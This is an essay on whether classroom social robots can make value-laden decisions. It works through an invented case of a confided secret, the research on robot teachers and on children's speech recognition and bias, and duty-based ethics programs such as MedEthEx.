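# Whether Robots Can Make Value-Laden Decisions in Classrooms and Other Social Settings

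## The question and an example from a classroom

A social robot is a physical robot that people interact with as if it were a social being, through speech, gesture and gaze. Schools in Japan, South Korea and Europe have tried social robots since the early 2000s, often for language practice and quizzes, and developers have proposed similar robots as companions for older people and minders for young children. Any robot that spends hours among people will face choices in which their interests conflict, such as whom to help first or whether to pass on something a child has said in confidence. Engineers, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether a robot can make such choices well. They also disagree about whether people should let robots make them, which is a separate question because a robot might be good at a job that people still have reason to keep.

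In an invented case, ten-year-old Mia whispers to her classroom's robot assistant that Jon copies her work, and she begs it not to tell. Jon is being loud, and the teacher is busy with another group. The robot can keep the secret, tell the teacher, or urge Mia to tell the teacher herself.

The two children are not the only stakeholders, meaning people whose interests the decision affects. Mia wants what she said kept private and presumably also wants the copying to stop, and those two wishes conflict. Jon has an interest in not being accused on one child's word and, though he may not feel it, in learning the material himself. The classmates would like quiet and fair marks. The teacher is responsible for the class but cannot act on what she doesn't know. Both sets of parents would expect to hear about some things and not others, and the school has to be able to defend whatever its robot did.

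The decision breaks into five steps, and a robot can go wrong at any of them.

1. **Read the situation.** The robot has to catch the whisper, attach it to the right child and work out what "copies" means here. Jon may be lifting answers in a test, or he may be looking across during an exercise that the teacher set for pairs. His noise could be mischief or enthusiasm.
2. **Find the norms.** A norm is a shared expectation in a group about what one should or should not do in a given setting. This classroom will have norms about copying, about telling tales, about promises to children and about what an assistant reports to the teacher.
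3. **Weigh the interests.** Mia's trust counts for something, and so does Jon's claim to a fair hearing. Somebody has to settle how much.
4. **Act.** Wording and timing belong to the act. A robot that advises Mia to speak to her teacher, loudly enough for Jon to hear, has given the secret away while trying to keep it.
5. **Answer for it.** Mia, or Jon's father, may ask why the robot did what it did, and somebody owes them a reply.

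The steps depend on one another. If the teacher did set pair work, Jon has broken no norm and the robot has very little left to weigh. The robot also cannot avoid the decision by doing nothing, because that would keep the secret.

### What the facts leave open

A value-laden decision is a choice that facts alone cannot settle, because it depends on which interests or norms count and how much. Suppose the robot knew all the facts, including who wrote which answer, what Mia is afraid of, and how the teacher would react. Two experienced teachers with the same knowledge could still disagree about what it should do. One might think that a child who confides in an adult must be able to trust that adult to keep the confidence, while the other might think that no assistant should keep things from the teacher in charge.

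Many decisions by machines are very different from this. In *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2017) discusses two machines that other writers had described in ethical terms. The first is a cash machine, which has to pay out the right amount of money. Sharkey questions whether there is any ambiguity about that amount, since the machine only checks a request against a balance. The second is a robot that Alan Winfield and colleagues programmed in 2014 to move into the path of another robot, which stood in for a human, before it could fall into a hole. Winfield's team called their robot "minimally ethical". Sharkey thinks it was making a safety decision, which requires an understanding of the physical surroundings but no interpretation of a human social situation. In her account, people need a morally competent decision-maker when the situation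 is ambiguous, the context has to be understood, and no single answer is correct.

That criterion is useful, but it does not distinguish between two kinds of ambiguity. The robot doesn't know whether Jon copied, but that question has one right answer, which someone might find by looking at the two exercise books. Whether to break Mia's confidence if he did copy remains open even after everyone has seen the books, and only this second kind of ambiguity makes the decision value-laden.

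The line between safety decisions and value-laden ones is also less fixed than Sharkey's examples suggest. When Winfield's team sent two stand-in humans towards the hole at once, the rescuing robot had no way of ranking them and sometimes switched back and forth between them. Better data on their positions would have shown which of them it could reach. If it could reach either but not both, somebody would have had to make a value judgement about whom to rescue first.

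Sharkey also distinguishes robots in social roles from decision software in general. A program that advises doctors works on information people give it offline, whereas a classroom robot has to gather information through its own sensors and work out the social meaning during the lesson.

### Four roles for a robot in a classroom

The number of value-laden decisions a robot faces depends on the role people give it. In 2016, Sharkey sorted classroom robots into four roles: teacher, companion or peer, care-eliciting companion, and telepresence robot.

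A robot teacher replaces the human for at least part of a lesson, so it needs authority and faces nearly every decision a teacher faces. It has to decide what counts as disruption, whom to praise, which sanction is fair and who gets help first. The best-known example is Saya, a humanoid with a female appearance that taught the principle of the lever in Japanese schools. It had a mannequin's body and a movable head that could show emotional expressions, and it could tell a class "Be quiet!" with an angry face. Questionnaires suggested that the elementary school pupils still enjoyed the class. But an operator in a control room watched and listened through cameras and ran the robot remotely, a setup researchers call "Wizard of Oz", so Saya did not itself judge that the class was too loud. The lessons are therefore evidence of how children respond to a reprimand from a robot, but not of whether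 a robot can tell when one is due. Many other reports of robots acting sensibly in classrooms leave the same doubt about whether the robot or a person made the decisions.

Robots that act as companions or peers don't have to control a class, but they still face smaller decisions, and children confide in them. Takayuki Kanda and colleagues placed a robot called Robovie with a class of 37 pupils, aged ten and eleven, in a Japanese elementary school over eight weeks. Robovie recognised the children by wireless tags, counted how often each one came, and promised to tell them a secret, such as that it liked the teacher, if they spent time with it. A child who has received secrets on those terms has some reason to expect the robot to keep the child's own secrets in return, so Mia's whisper is a foreseeable result of the design. Even the choice of a game can favour some children over others. Rubi,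 a robot that spent two weeks among toddlers, switched between games according to the number of faces it detected and the touches it had received in the last minute, so the toddlers who crowded round it influenced the choice and a shy one at the back presumably didn't.

A care-eliciting companion is a robot that seems to need help. Fumihide Tanaka and Shizuko Matsuzoe gave 17 Japanese children, aged three to six, a small robot that made mistakes. The children remembered English verbs they had taught the robot better than verbs an experimenter had taught them. Such a robot might have to choose which child gets to help, or whether to object when a child hits it. Its designers have already chosen how incompetent to make it seem.

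A telepresence robot lets a person speak and act from a distance. South Korean schools used one called EngKey to bring in English teachers from the Philippines, with field tests in 29 elementary schools. The remote teacher still makes the value-laden decisions, but sees less of the room than a teacher standing in it. EngKey could also run autonomously, which is useful when the connection fails, but the robot must then make any decision that comes up.

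Mia treats her robot as a companion, but the school presumably put it there to assist the teacher. It therefore fits none of these categories neatly, and much of the difficulty comes from its combining the two roles.

### Yardsticks for a moral machine

"Can a robot make moral decisions?" is too broad a question to answer, but two schemes help divide it into narrower ones. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), by the philosopher James Moor, sorts machines by how ethics enters into what they do.

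An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's simplest example is a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, like a cash machine or a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. Moor says such a machine acts *from* ethics, while a cash machine only acts *according to* it. A full ethical agent does all this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor's main example is a normal adult human.

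Mia's case helps show how the four kinds of agent differ. If the robot only stores her words and the teacher reads the log that evening, it is an ethical impact agent. If its makers programmed it to answer every complaint about a classmate with "please tell your teacher", it would be an implicit agent, and it might do fairly well. An explicit agent would have to notice that a promise to Mia conflicts with fairness to Jon, and find a response that suits these two children. In 2009 Moor called explicit agents futuristic, but he thought they were the right target because full agency was too much to aim for and implicit agency too little.

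He also proposed checking a robot's ethical decisions by asking for its justifications and seeing whether they hold up against those of good human decision-makers. This would be more informative than comparing verdicts, since people often disagree about ethics. He distinguished competence from permission. A robot may be perfectly competent to choose somebody's next meal, he wrote, but that person would still probably, and justifiably, prefer to choose for herself.

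The other scheme comes from psychology and computer science. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), Bertram Malle and Matthias Scheutz list five elements of moral competence:

| Element | What it would take in Mia's case |
|---|---|
| A system of norms | Knowing what this class expects about copying, secrets and noise |
| A moral vocabulary | Having words such as "cheating", "unfair", "promise" and "sorry", and using them correctly |
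| Moral cognition and affect | Noticing that someone may have broken a norm, and judging how far Jon is to blame |
| Moral decision-making and action | Choosing among the three options in the light of the norms |
| Moral communication | Explaining the choice to Mia, or to Jon, in a suitable tone |

An entity can have some of these capacities and lack others. A robot might classify copying as wrong quite reliably but be unable to work out what to do about it. Malle and Scheutz find a similar gap in young children, who detect many violations before they can build norms into their own plans. Their list is therefore more useful than Moor's for assessing a robot that has only some of the capacities. It also lets them set aside the argument over "moral agency", including questions about souls and free will, and ask which capacities a robot would need for a particular job.

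As its authors openly acknowledge, the list is not meant to define "true" moral competence. They collect what ordinary people expect of one another and ask what would convince people to ascribe the same capacities to a robot. But people can be convinced too easily, and children perhaps more easily than others.

### What classroom robots do now

Most robots in schools do modest jobs. *Social robots for education* (Ferrer and Aymerich Franch, 2026) traced 206 real deployments of 43 robot models in 28 countries, in settings from kindergartens to universities and occupational therapy centres. The most common functions were "edutainment", entertainment, teaching programming and psychological support; keeping order was not among them. A robot that provides psychological support encourages children who may be in difficulty to confide in it. A school district in New York had a more ambitious plan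 to try a seated humanoid called Sally as a teaching assistant in 2026, but paused the project after concerns about pupils' privacy, the Hindustan Times reported.

Whether the robots help children learn depends a good deal on what they are compared with. *Social robots* (de Winter, Dodou and colleagues, 2026) covers 146 studies in which a physical robot trained people in cognitive skills, 78 of them with a control group. It reports the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, where by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The robots' effect was 0.75 compared with no training at all, which mostly confirms that teaching helps, but only 0.20 compared with a tablet, laptop or other virtual interface.

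The overall effect in the comparison with human teachers was 0.31, but this averages two very different arrangements. The effect was 0.88 in the 18 comparisons where the robot worked alongside a human teacher and −0.06 in the 27 where it worked without one.

De Winter and colleagues conclude that robots in the place of teachers are "ineffective", which seems too harsh. In nearly all the studies, pupils in every group improved, so a difference of about zero from a human teacher means that the robot's pupils learned roughly as much, at least on the narrow tasks that such experiments use. The 0.88 probably overstates the robots' contribution, since a class with a teacher and a robot has more resources than a class with only a teacher. The collection also mixes randomised trials with weaker designs and weights them all equally. The effects were much larger outside Europe (0.53) than within it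 (0.17), a gap that remained after the researchers allowed for the type of control group. None of the outcomes measured how a robot treated anybody, so a robot that raised vocabulary scores could still handle Mia's secret very badly.

Still, co-teaching has the best results, and de Winter and colleagues recommend it, partly because current robots often cannot manage classroom dynamics or cope with unforeseen events. But it does not keep value-laden decisions away from the robot, because the teacher can be in the room and busy with other work, as Mia's teacher is, and co-teaching is meant to allow that.

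The literature search behind these figures ended in September 2024, so we can learn little from them about robots that run on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. *A Humanoid Social Robot as a Teaching Assistant in the Classroom* (Sievers, 2025) is one candid field report on such a robot. Sievers connected Pepper, a humanoid 120 centimetres tall, to OpenAI's GPT-4 and took it three times to a ninth-grade biology class at a German high school. Groups of four or five pupils sat with the robot in a separate room for about ten minutes while the others stayed with their teacher. Sievers had put the teacher's material into the model's instructions, and the robot led the pupils through it and answered questions that went beyond it.

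Of the 18 pupils who gave feedback, 16 found learning with the robot a useful addition to lessons and two found it partly so, although some wondered why they shouldn't just use their phones. They rated the robot's competence at around 24 on a scale from 6 to 30. Pepper frequently failed to understand them, but Sievers remarks that these failures seem to have lowered the competence ratings little or not at all. The sample was tiny, there was no comparison group or test of what the pupils learned, and the ratings covered general competence, not moral competence. Even so, the high ratings despite frequent misunderstandings are a reason for caution about any measure based on what people ascribe to a robot.

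The instructions that Sievers published for the language model concern biology. They tell it to ask questions, keep to the material and explain one thing at a time, but they do not cover quarrels, confidences or when to fetch the teacher from the other room. If a pupil had raised something like Mia's complaint, the model's reply would have depended on its training, and it might have been sensible. But Pepper probably would not have heard Mia's whisper, because it did best with pupils who sat close, spoke up, articulated clearly and did not pause to think mid-sentence.

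## Working out what is happening in the room

Before a robot can decide anything about Mia's whisper, it has to process the scene in several steps. Microphones and cameras turn the room into signals. Software searches those signals for speech and faces, transcribes the words, tries to match them to the right child, and may label a posture or an expression. Another program, now often a language model, then infers what a child is doing and why.

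Each stage can use only the information passed on by the stage before it. When Sievers connected Pepper to GPT-4, his program sent the model what the pupils said as text, along with the dialogue so far, so the text would have been the same for a sincere "fine" and a sulky one.

### The argument from intentions

Sharkey's 2016 discussion of classroom robots addresses that last stage. She argues that to control a class fairly, a robot must tell misbehaviour from behaviour that merely resembles it, which usually depends on what the child intends. A quiet child may be studying or sullenly refusing to take part, and a loud one may be contributing to the discussion or disrupting it. A child who was working a minute ago can also become the ringleader of a disturbance, so a robot would need some idea of what each pupil is likely to do next. Sharkey borrows part of her case from Christof Heyns, a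 United Nations special rapporteur, who argued in 2013 against letting robots make lethal decisions, partly because they do not understand the intentions behind people's actions. She grants that a robot teacher makes no lethal decisions, but she thinks it lacks the same abilities and is unlikely to gain them soon.

The argument assumes both that fair control depends on children's intentions and that robots cannot read those intentions. The first premise seems right wherever a robot blames or singles out a child, but it is weaker for milder measures. If a class is too noisy for anyone to hear, a teacher may ask everyone to quieten down without working out anyone's intentions, and a robot might do the same.

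The second premise is a claim about evidence, and the comparison with teachers is a little unfair to robots because teachers can't see intentions either. They infer them from the task they set, how Jon behaved last week, whom he is sitting next to and what he has just said. So the premise depends largely on whether a robot can collect enough of the same clues, many of which come from speech.

### Hearing what children say

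Researchers usually measure the accuracy of speech recognition software by its word error rate. They add up the words that the software gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, and divide by the number of words the person spoke. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%. When a child in one test said "firetruck" and a model transcribed it as "why do not you wear", the rate was 500%.

That example comes from a competition that the company DrivenData finished in April 2026. Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz report in *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti* that leading speech models had error rates of 40 to 80% on children's speech, compared with less than 10% for the best systems on adult speech. Competitors trained models on about 515 hours of children's recordings, and the winner brought the rate down to 19.4%. The company then retrained the winning approach on more data. DrivenData's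 *On Top of Pasketti* gives the released model's error rate as 31% for children aged three and four, 11% from five to seven, 10% from eight to eleven, and 5% from twelve up, so the model would get about one word in ten wrong for a ten-year-old like Mia.

Classrooms are harder. On noisy classroom audio, the winner's best model still had an error rate of about 48%, in interim results from before the retraining. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) describes a system that reached 18% on 877 utterances by preschool children aged three to five, while recordings made in homes gave rates between 21 and 111%. But the preschool recordings seem to have come from head-mounted cameras, which keep the microphone closer to at least one speaker than a robot across the room would be. Speech recognition can still work in loud noise if the speaker is near. In *Human-robot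 conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026), a robot got 7.18% of characters wrong amid loud simulated noise, about the same as with a hand-held microphone, though the test involved one person talking from a metre away in a laboratory.

Mia is whispering, which some dictation systems transcribe poorly. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compares systems that all had error rates between 0.8 and 2.5% on normal speech. On whispered speech, four of them left out 26 to 32% of the words, while most of the others left out hardly any. Speech models can transcribe whispers well. One version of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech model, had an error rate of only 2.1% on them. Another had an error rate of 42.9%, nearly all of it missing words, because a filter in front of the model misclassified much of the whispering as non-speech and dropped it. If a robot's filter dropped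 Mia's whisper, the later stages of its system would receive no sign that she had spoken, not even a garbled sentence.

Jon's noise could cause the same problem. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) reports that when two people talk at once, software often transcribes only the louder one, whereas human listeners usually get both right. The researchers found this while checking transcripts that were wrong even though the software had given them high confidence scores.

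Some developers design around the problem. *Yeah, I Can Play That* (2026) describes musical activities with Pepper in a daycare centre in Lübeck. The robot could not reliably recognise what the children said, so the researchers scripted its side of the conversation in advance and put a "yes" and a "no" button on its tablet. This is sensible for a music session, but two buttons would not be enough for a child who wanted to confide something.

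### What happened when robots met pupils

Faces and gestures might make up for some of what the microphone misses. A robot tutor in a Swedish elementary school was designed to rely on them, since it did not process speech. The researchers told pupils that it would try to understand them in other ways, such as by reading their facial expressions. Over three and a half months, it guided children through map-reading and a game about sustainability on an interactive table. Serholt (2018), in *Breakdowns in children's interactions with a robotic tutor*, analysed over 14 hours of video from these sessions, which involved six pupils and 41 breakdowns according to her doctoral thesis. She treated it as a sign of a breakdown when a child became upset, stopped working, turned to something else or called for the researcher.

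Serholt (2017), in *Child–Robot Interaction in Education*, found four causes for what went wrong in the sessions. The first was that the robot failed to engage pupils at the start and then did not notice that they had misunderstood the task. Some pupils said aloud that they did not know what to do, or shrugged while pointing at the task, and others withdrew, all cues that most adults would catch. The second and third causes were that the robot's guidance contradicted the right answer and that the game behaved in ways pupils found inconsistent or unfair. The fourth was a touch sensor fault that often kept the table from registering a correct answer, so the robot misjudged the child and offered more help instead of praise. Serholt concludes that the sessions could not have taken place without a researcher there to help.

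On the tapes, pupils working in pairs sometimes made fun of the robot when its guidance confused them, and some took over its menu when its turn came because they had no other way to influence what it did. A robot scanning for misbehaviour would have detected some here, but to judge the pupils fairly, it would have had to infer that its own failures had provoked them. Sharkey's argument leaves out this problem, though six pupils are too few to estimate how often it arises.

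In a later Swedish study, *Trouble and Repair in Child–Robot Interaction*, Serholt, Pareto and colleagues (2020) used a Pepper robot that could listen and acted autonomously. They filmed it as a pupil whom children taught a simple addition game, and analysed just over three hours of video from nine group sessions with 33 children in grades two and four. They defined trouble as anything that seemed to disrupt the flow of the interaction. Trouble and the attempts to repair it took up 26.4% of that time, and 32 of the 33 children experienced some trouble. The robot gave no spoken response 83 times when one seemed called for, made 28 irrelevant comments and interrupted a child 21 times. Its movements appeared dismissive 15 times, as when it turned its back on a child.

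The robot's nodding was perhaps its most misleading habit. When one boy answered its question by saying he didn't know, the robot nodded silently, so he moved up to its face and told it again. Another boy had to explain the scoring twice because the robot had not registered his first explanation. After a stretch of similar trouble, one girl stood still for a few seconds and then said she didn't want to play any more. Someone who saw only those last seconds might think she was being uncooperative.

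A trial in the United States ran into similar limits. Gerald LeTendre, a professor of education, describes it in *What social robots can teach America's students*, published in Youth Today. He and a graduate student took Pepper into a public elementary and middle school, where bells, loudspeaker announcements and other conversations made it harder for the robot to follow what people said. Pepper could answer "How old are you?" but not "What age are you?" LeTendre adds that such robots cannot track several faces in a small group, so they miss a listener's frown or eye roll. His account is an experienced observer's report and gives no sample size or error rates.

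Language models have largely removed the problem with fixed phrasings, so part of this record is out of date. Even so, the robot in Sievers's biology lessons worked best in a quiz where pupils only had to answer "true" or "false", and it was more likely to misunderstand longer or more complicated statements. A pupil explaining why he shouted out would presumably need a longer statement.

*Insights from Interviews with Teachers and Students* (Schenk, Schiffer and Song, 2025) reports the views of eleven computer science teachers at a German convention and interviews with five pupils. The teachers would trust a robot with almost all the subject matter but wanted to keep emotional support and pedagogical questions for themselves. The study did not test any robot's perception, and Schenk, Schiffer and Song caution against generalising from so few people. Dividing the work this way is also difficult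 in practice, because a pupil who stares at a worksheet may need a hint about loops or may have been crying at break, and the robot has to tell which before it can decide whether to help or leave the pupil to the teacher.

### From a face to a reason

Machines can detect some inner states well enough to be useful. In 2012 Bilge Mutlu and Daniel Szafir had a humanoid robot tell a story to people wearing headsets that recorded their brains' electrical activity. When the signal suggested that attention was dropping, the robot raised its voice and gestured more. These listeners remembered the story better than listeners for whom the robot did the same at random moments. But the robot did not have to identify why attention had dropped, since a louder voice might help whatever the cause.

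Discipline does depend on why. Sharkey points out that a strong reading of arousal may come from something else going on in the classroom and have nothing to do with the lesson. The same holds for expressions. A frown can accompany anger at a classmate, concentration on a fraction, or sun in the eyes, so software that labels every frown correctly would still leave the robot to choose among the explanations. (European Union law restricts emotion recognition in schools, a matter for the later discussion of what people should let robots do.)

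A language model that also takes in images might do better, since it can combine the frown with the worksheet and the words. *Yeah, I Can Play That* suggests that such models could help a robot understand children's actions without the children having to describe them, although the Lübeck team did not rely on one in its first sessions. Tests of social understanding that give a model a written story or a short clip can show whether it draws sensible conclusions from the clues supplied, but in a classroom the robot has to find the clues itself. The model might have learned that children look at each other's books during pair work, and still accuse Jon because it had no information that the teacher had set pair work.

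### How often an accusation would be right

Even a very accurate detector would make many false accusations, because most children are not misbehaving most of the time. Suppose a robot judges once a minute whether each of 25 pupils is disrupting the lesson. In 40 minutes it makes 1,000 judgements. If 20 of them concern real disruption, and the detector is right 95% of the time whether or not the pupil is being disruptive, it would correctly detect about 19 cases of disruption and make about 49 false accusations.

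It then flags 19 of the 20 real cases and 5% of the other 980, which makes 49 false alarms. Only 19 of its 68 flags, or 28%, are correct. These figures are hypothetical, but the same problem arises whenever the behaviour is rare.

To see what would be good enough, let *a* be the detector's accuracy on both kinds of case. The share of accusations that are correct is

20*a* / (20*a* + 980(1 − *a*)).

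For that share to reach 90%, *a* has to be 882/884, or about 99.8%. The robot could afford one mistake in 442 judgements.

In a rowdier class, a larger share of the accusations would be correct. With 200 real cases in 1,000, the 95% detector makes 190 correct accusations and 40 false ones, so 83% are correct. Requiring two separate flags before the robot accuses a pupil also seems to help. In the calmer class, if the detector's errors were independent, about 18 correct accusations would remain and only two or three false ones, so 88% would be correct. The errors would probably not be independent, though. If the detector mistakes Jon's enthusiasm for mischief because he is loud, it will very likely do so again a minute later, when he is still loud.

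How much the false alarms matter depends on how the robot responds to them. Forty-nine unnecessary glances at a pupil are harmless. Forty-nine reprimands in one lesson would be intolerable, and 49 entries in a behaviour record might be worse because they would remain after the lesson.

### Which children a robot gets wrong

A robot teacher's errors can disadvantage some children more than others, even if it is not prejudiced against them. This is a problem for the argument that robot teachers would be fairer than people. Sievers cites the claim that a robot tutor is free from bias about pupils' gender, ethnicity or social background.

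Speech recognition is the best-documented case. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) summarises research on commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. These systems made more errors with African American speakers than with white speakers, about twice as many by other accounts. The gap was widest for speakers of African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and sound patterns, and the main cause was that the training data included few such speakers. In a comparison of four groups from the Pacific Northwest, white speakers had the lowest error rates, followed by speakers of African American English, Yakama English and Chicano English. Another study found the worst results for women who spoke minority dialects.

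Speech recognition errors on African American English come partly from its sounds. Speakers often drop the last consonant of a cluster, so that "cold" sounds like "coal". *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) reports that an earlier study linked more of the errors to this feature than to any other. The paper also mentions a grammatical source of errors, "habitual *be*". If Mia spoke this dialect, "Jon be copying" would mean that he copies regularly, and software that transcribed it as "Jon is copying" would make it sound like a single incident.

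Speech recognition also works poorly for other groups of children, for different reasons. Slurred or slow speech affects up to 78% of children with cerebral palsy and can lower recognition accuracy to 50 or 60%, according to *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026). In recordings of autism assessments, *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) found higher error rates for children with more severe symptoms, both in those aged eight or under and in older children. Good scores on standard tests give little assurance that a system will avoid such problems. In *Talking to Robots*, Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025) ran four leading speech systems on eight datasets that included accented, noisy and impaired speech. The systems had similar scores on the usual benchmarks, but on these datasets they differed considerably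 in their biases and in how readily they produced words that nobody had spoken.

Cameras have had similar problems with skin tone. In 2009, reports showed that the face-tracking software in some Hewlett-Packard webcams followed white faces but not black ones. The company fixed the problem, which Sharkey assumes the developers had not noticed. In a classroom, the effects could be hard to spot. Rubi, the robot that chose games for toddlers partly by counting faces, would not have counted a child whose face its software missed.

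Average accuracy can hide all this. Suppose the 980 innocent moments from the earlier example were split equally between two groups of pupils who behave the same way. With a false-alarm rate of 5% for one group and 10% for the other, the first would receive about 25 undeserved accusations and the second 49.

### Faster progress, and the option of asking

People who think robots could manage this step can fairly reply that machine perception has improved quickly. The tutor in Serholt's first study could not process speech at all. By 2026 a freely available model made about one error in ten words with children of Mia's age, and the best competition entries had cost an estimated $50 to $250 in computing time. Flasterstein and colleagues think the most direct way to improve further is to collect more recordings of younger children, certain dialects and noisy rooms. Sharkey's doubts about the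 near future date from 2016, and they look weaker now, at least where hearing is concerned.

Instead of guessing, a robot could also ask Mia what she means by "copies", or ask the teacher whether the class is supposed to be working in pairs. Either answer might quickly clear up something the robot could not learn by watching Jon. A new human assistant would do the same. This answers a large part of Sharkey's argument, because a robot that can ask about intentions does not have to infer them from facial expressions.

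To ask at the right moment, however, the robot must detect when it may have misheard. *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech* (2026) is part of research on how to tell which transcripts of children's speech are reliable. The cases described earlier show why this is difficult. Software transcribed the louder of two speakers and reported high confidence, and when a filter discards a whisper, there is no transcript to assess.

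The robot must then understand the answer, using the same speech recognition. In the Swedish addition game, Pepper repeatedly asked "Have you come up with the answer?" when the child had already given one, which became part of the trouble. Children may also volunteer little to a robot. When Serholt had 25 pupils build a LEGO house following instructions from either a person or a robot, they asked the person for help 1.69 times on average and never asked the robot.

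Asking a question can also do harm. "Did you say that Jon copies your work?" gives Mia away if Jon is within earshot. If the robot asks Jon directly, he has a reason to deny copying. The teacher would be the best person to consult, but she is busy with another group, and a robot that checked all 68 of its suspicions with her would interrupt her more than once a minute. Even if she confirms that Jon was copying, the robot will still have to decide what to do about Mia's request.

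## Robots programmed with moral principles

Suppose the robot has correctly established that Mia whispered, Jon copied, and the teacher had not set pair work. It still needs a way to use those facts to choose among its three options, and the most direct way is for its designers to build a moral theory into it. In *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen call this the top-down approach. By their definition, which Sharkey quotes, designers take a specific ethical theory, analyse what a machine would have to compute to follow it, and use that analysis to guide the design of the software.

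The simplest way to program a machine with moral principles is to have it calculate which action produces the most happiness. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called Jeremy that follows Jeremy Bentham's theory that the right action produces the greatest net pleasure. For each action and each person it affects, a user enters how pleasant the result would be, from −2 to 2, and how likely it is, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, so a very unpleasant result that is very likely counts as −1.6. It then adds up the products for everyone affected and recommends the action with the highest total.

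Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, thought a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person with the same data. But they objected to the theory itself because it could approve of killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, so they turned to a theory with several duties.

### Scoring an action on several duties

The philosopher W. D. Ross held that people have several prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty outweighs them. They include keeping promises, treating people as they deserve, doing good and avoiding harm. When two duties conflict, Ross offers little advice beyond using intuition. The Andersons thought this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing, and they wanted a procedure that a program could carry out.

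The program MedEthEx gives advice on a single dilemma. When a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health-care professional has recommended, the professional must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program considers three duties: nonmaleficence (avoiding or preventing harm), beneficence (improving the patient's life) and respect for autonomy. Each action gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction.

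Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. A decision is fully autonomous when it is based on a sufficient understanding of the medical facts and the patient is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of things like pain or irrational fear.

In one of the original cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. His long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The scores are as follows.

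| | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Difference in favour of accepting | −4 | −4 | +3 |

Two duties favour trying again by the largest possible margin, and one favours accepting the patient's decision. The experts nevertheless chose to accept it, because it is fully autonomous and concerns the patient's own body. The team relied on the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and on its own ethicist for such answers.

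### Learning a principle from four cases

MedEthEx learned from this case and three others. In the first, a patient refuses a drug because of false rumours about it, but the drug would only ease the symptoms of a passing virus, so the doctor should accept the refusal. In the second, a man with incurable cancer has convinced himself that he is free of it and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, so the doctor should try again to change his mind. The doctor should also try again in the third, where a patient refuses simple surgery on a large facial growth, apparently because depression has led him to believe that he is meant to be an outcast.

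The program uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The positive examples were the four cases with the experts' answers. The researchers created the negative examples by swapping the right and wrong actions. MedEthEx then looked for minimum score differences that would separate the two sets and found four rules. One action is preferable to another if it satisfies any row of this table.

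| Rule | Nonmaleficence difference | Beneficence difference | Autonomy difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | at least 3 |
| 2 | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
| 3 | at least 1 | any | at least −2 |
| 4 | any | at least 3 | at least −2 |

Accepting the patient's refusal of antibiotics has an autonomy difference of 3, so it satisfies rule 1. Trying again to change the patient's mind satisfies no rule, because its autonomy difference is −3. Under the rules, a health-care worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate nonmaleficence at all or beneficence severely, but should accept a fully autonomous refusal no matter how much harm results.

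The dilemma has only 18 possible cases, since harm and benefit can each be at stake to three degrees and the decision is either fully autonomous or not. The system learned a compact principle from four cases that settled the other 14. An ethicist could have judged all 18 quickly, so the principle is more interesting than the answers, because nobody had programmed it in. The principle can only be as good as the judgements behind it, and Anderson and colleagues admit that the system can learn one only to the extent that ethical experts agree about the cases.

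Why not simply give each duty a weight and add up the scores? The researchers considered weights too crude, and two of their cases show the problem. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be positive weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. For autonomy to win in the antibiotic case,

3*a* > 4*n* + 4*b*.

In the cancer case, trying again is ahead by 2 on nonmaleficence and 2 on beneficence and behind by 2 on autonomy. For it to win,

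2*n* + 2*b* > 2*a*, and therefore 4*n* + 4*b* > 4*a*.

Together these would make 3*a* greater than 4*a*, which is impossible for a positive weight. But the scale is part of the problem. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +9 instead of +2, some set of weights would reproduce all 18 answers. Choosing a scale therefore means taking a view on how special a fully autonomous decision is.

The advice also depends heavily on the scores. Suppose the man with the infection refused the antibiotic because of a false rumour. His refusal would no longer be fully autonomous, and the score for accepting it would drop from +2 to +1. The differences in favour of trying again would then be 4, 4 and −2, which satisfies rule 3, so the advice would reverse. A one-point change on one duty thus decides whether the doctor argues with a man who will probably die. MedEthEx relies on the health-care worker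 to judge the man's state of mind by answering a series of questions about him.

### From an adviser to a robot

The Andersons had practical reasons for starting with a program that advises people. People can supply information the program lacks, and it can refer difficult cases back to them. The public might also accept a machine that gives advice more readily than one that acts on its own conclusions.

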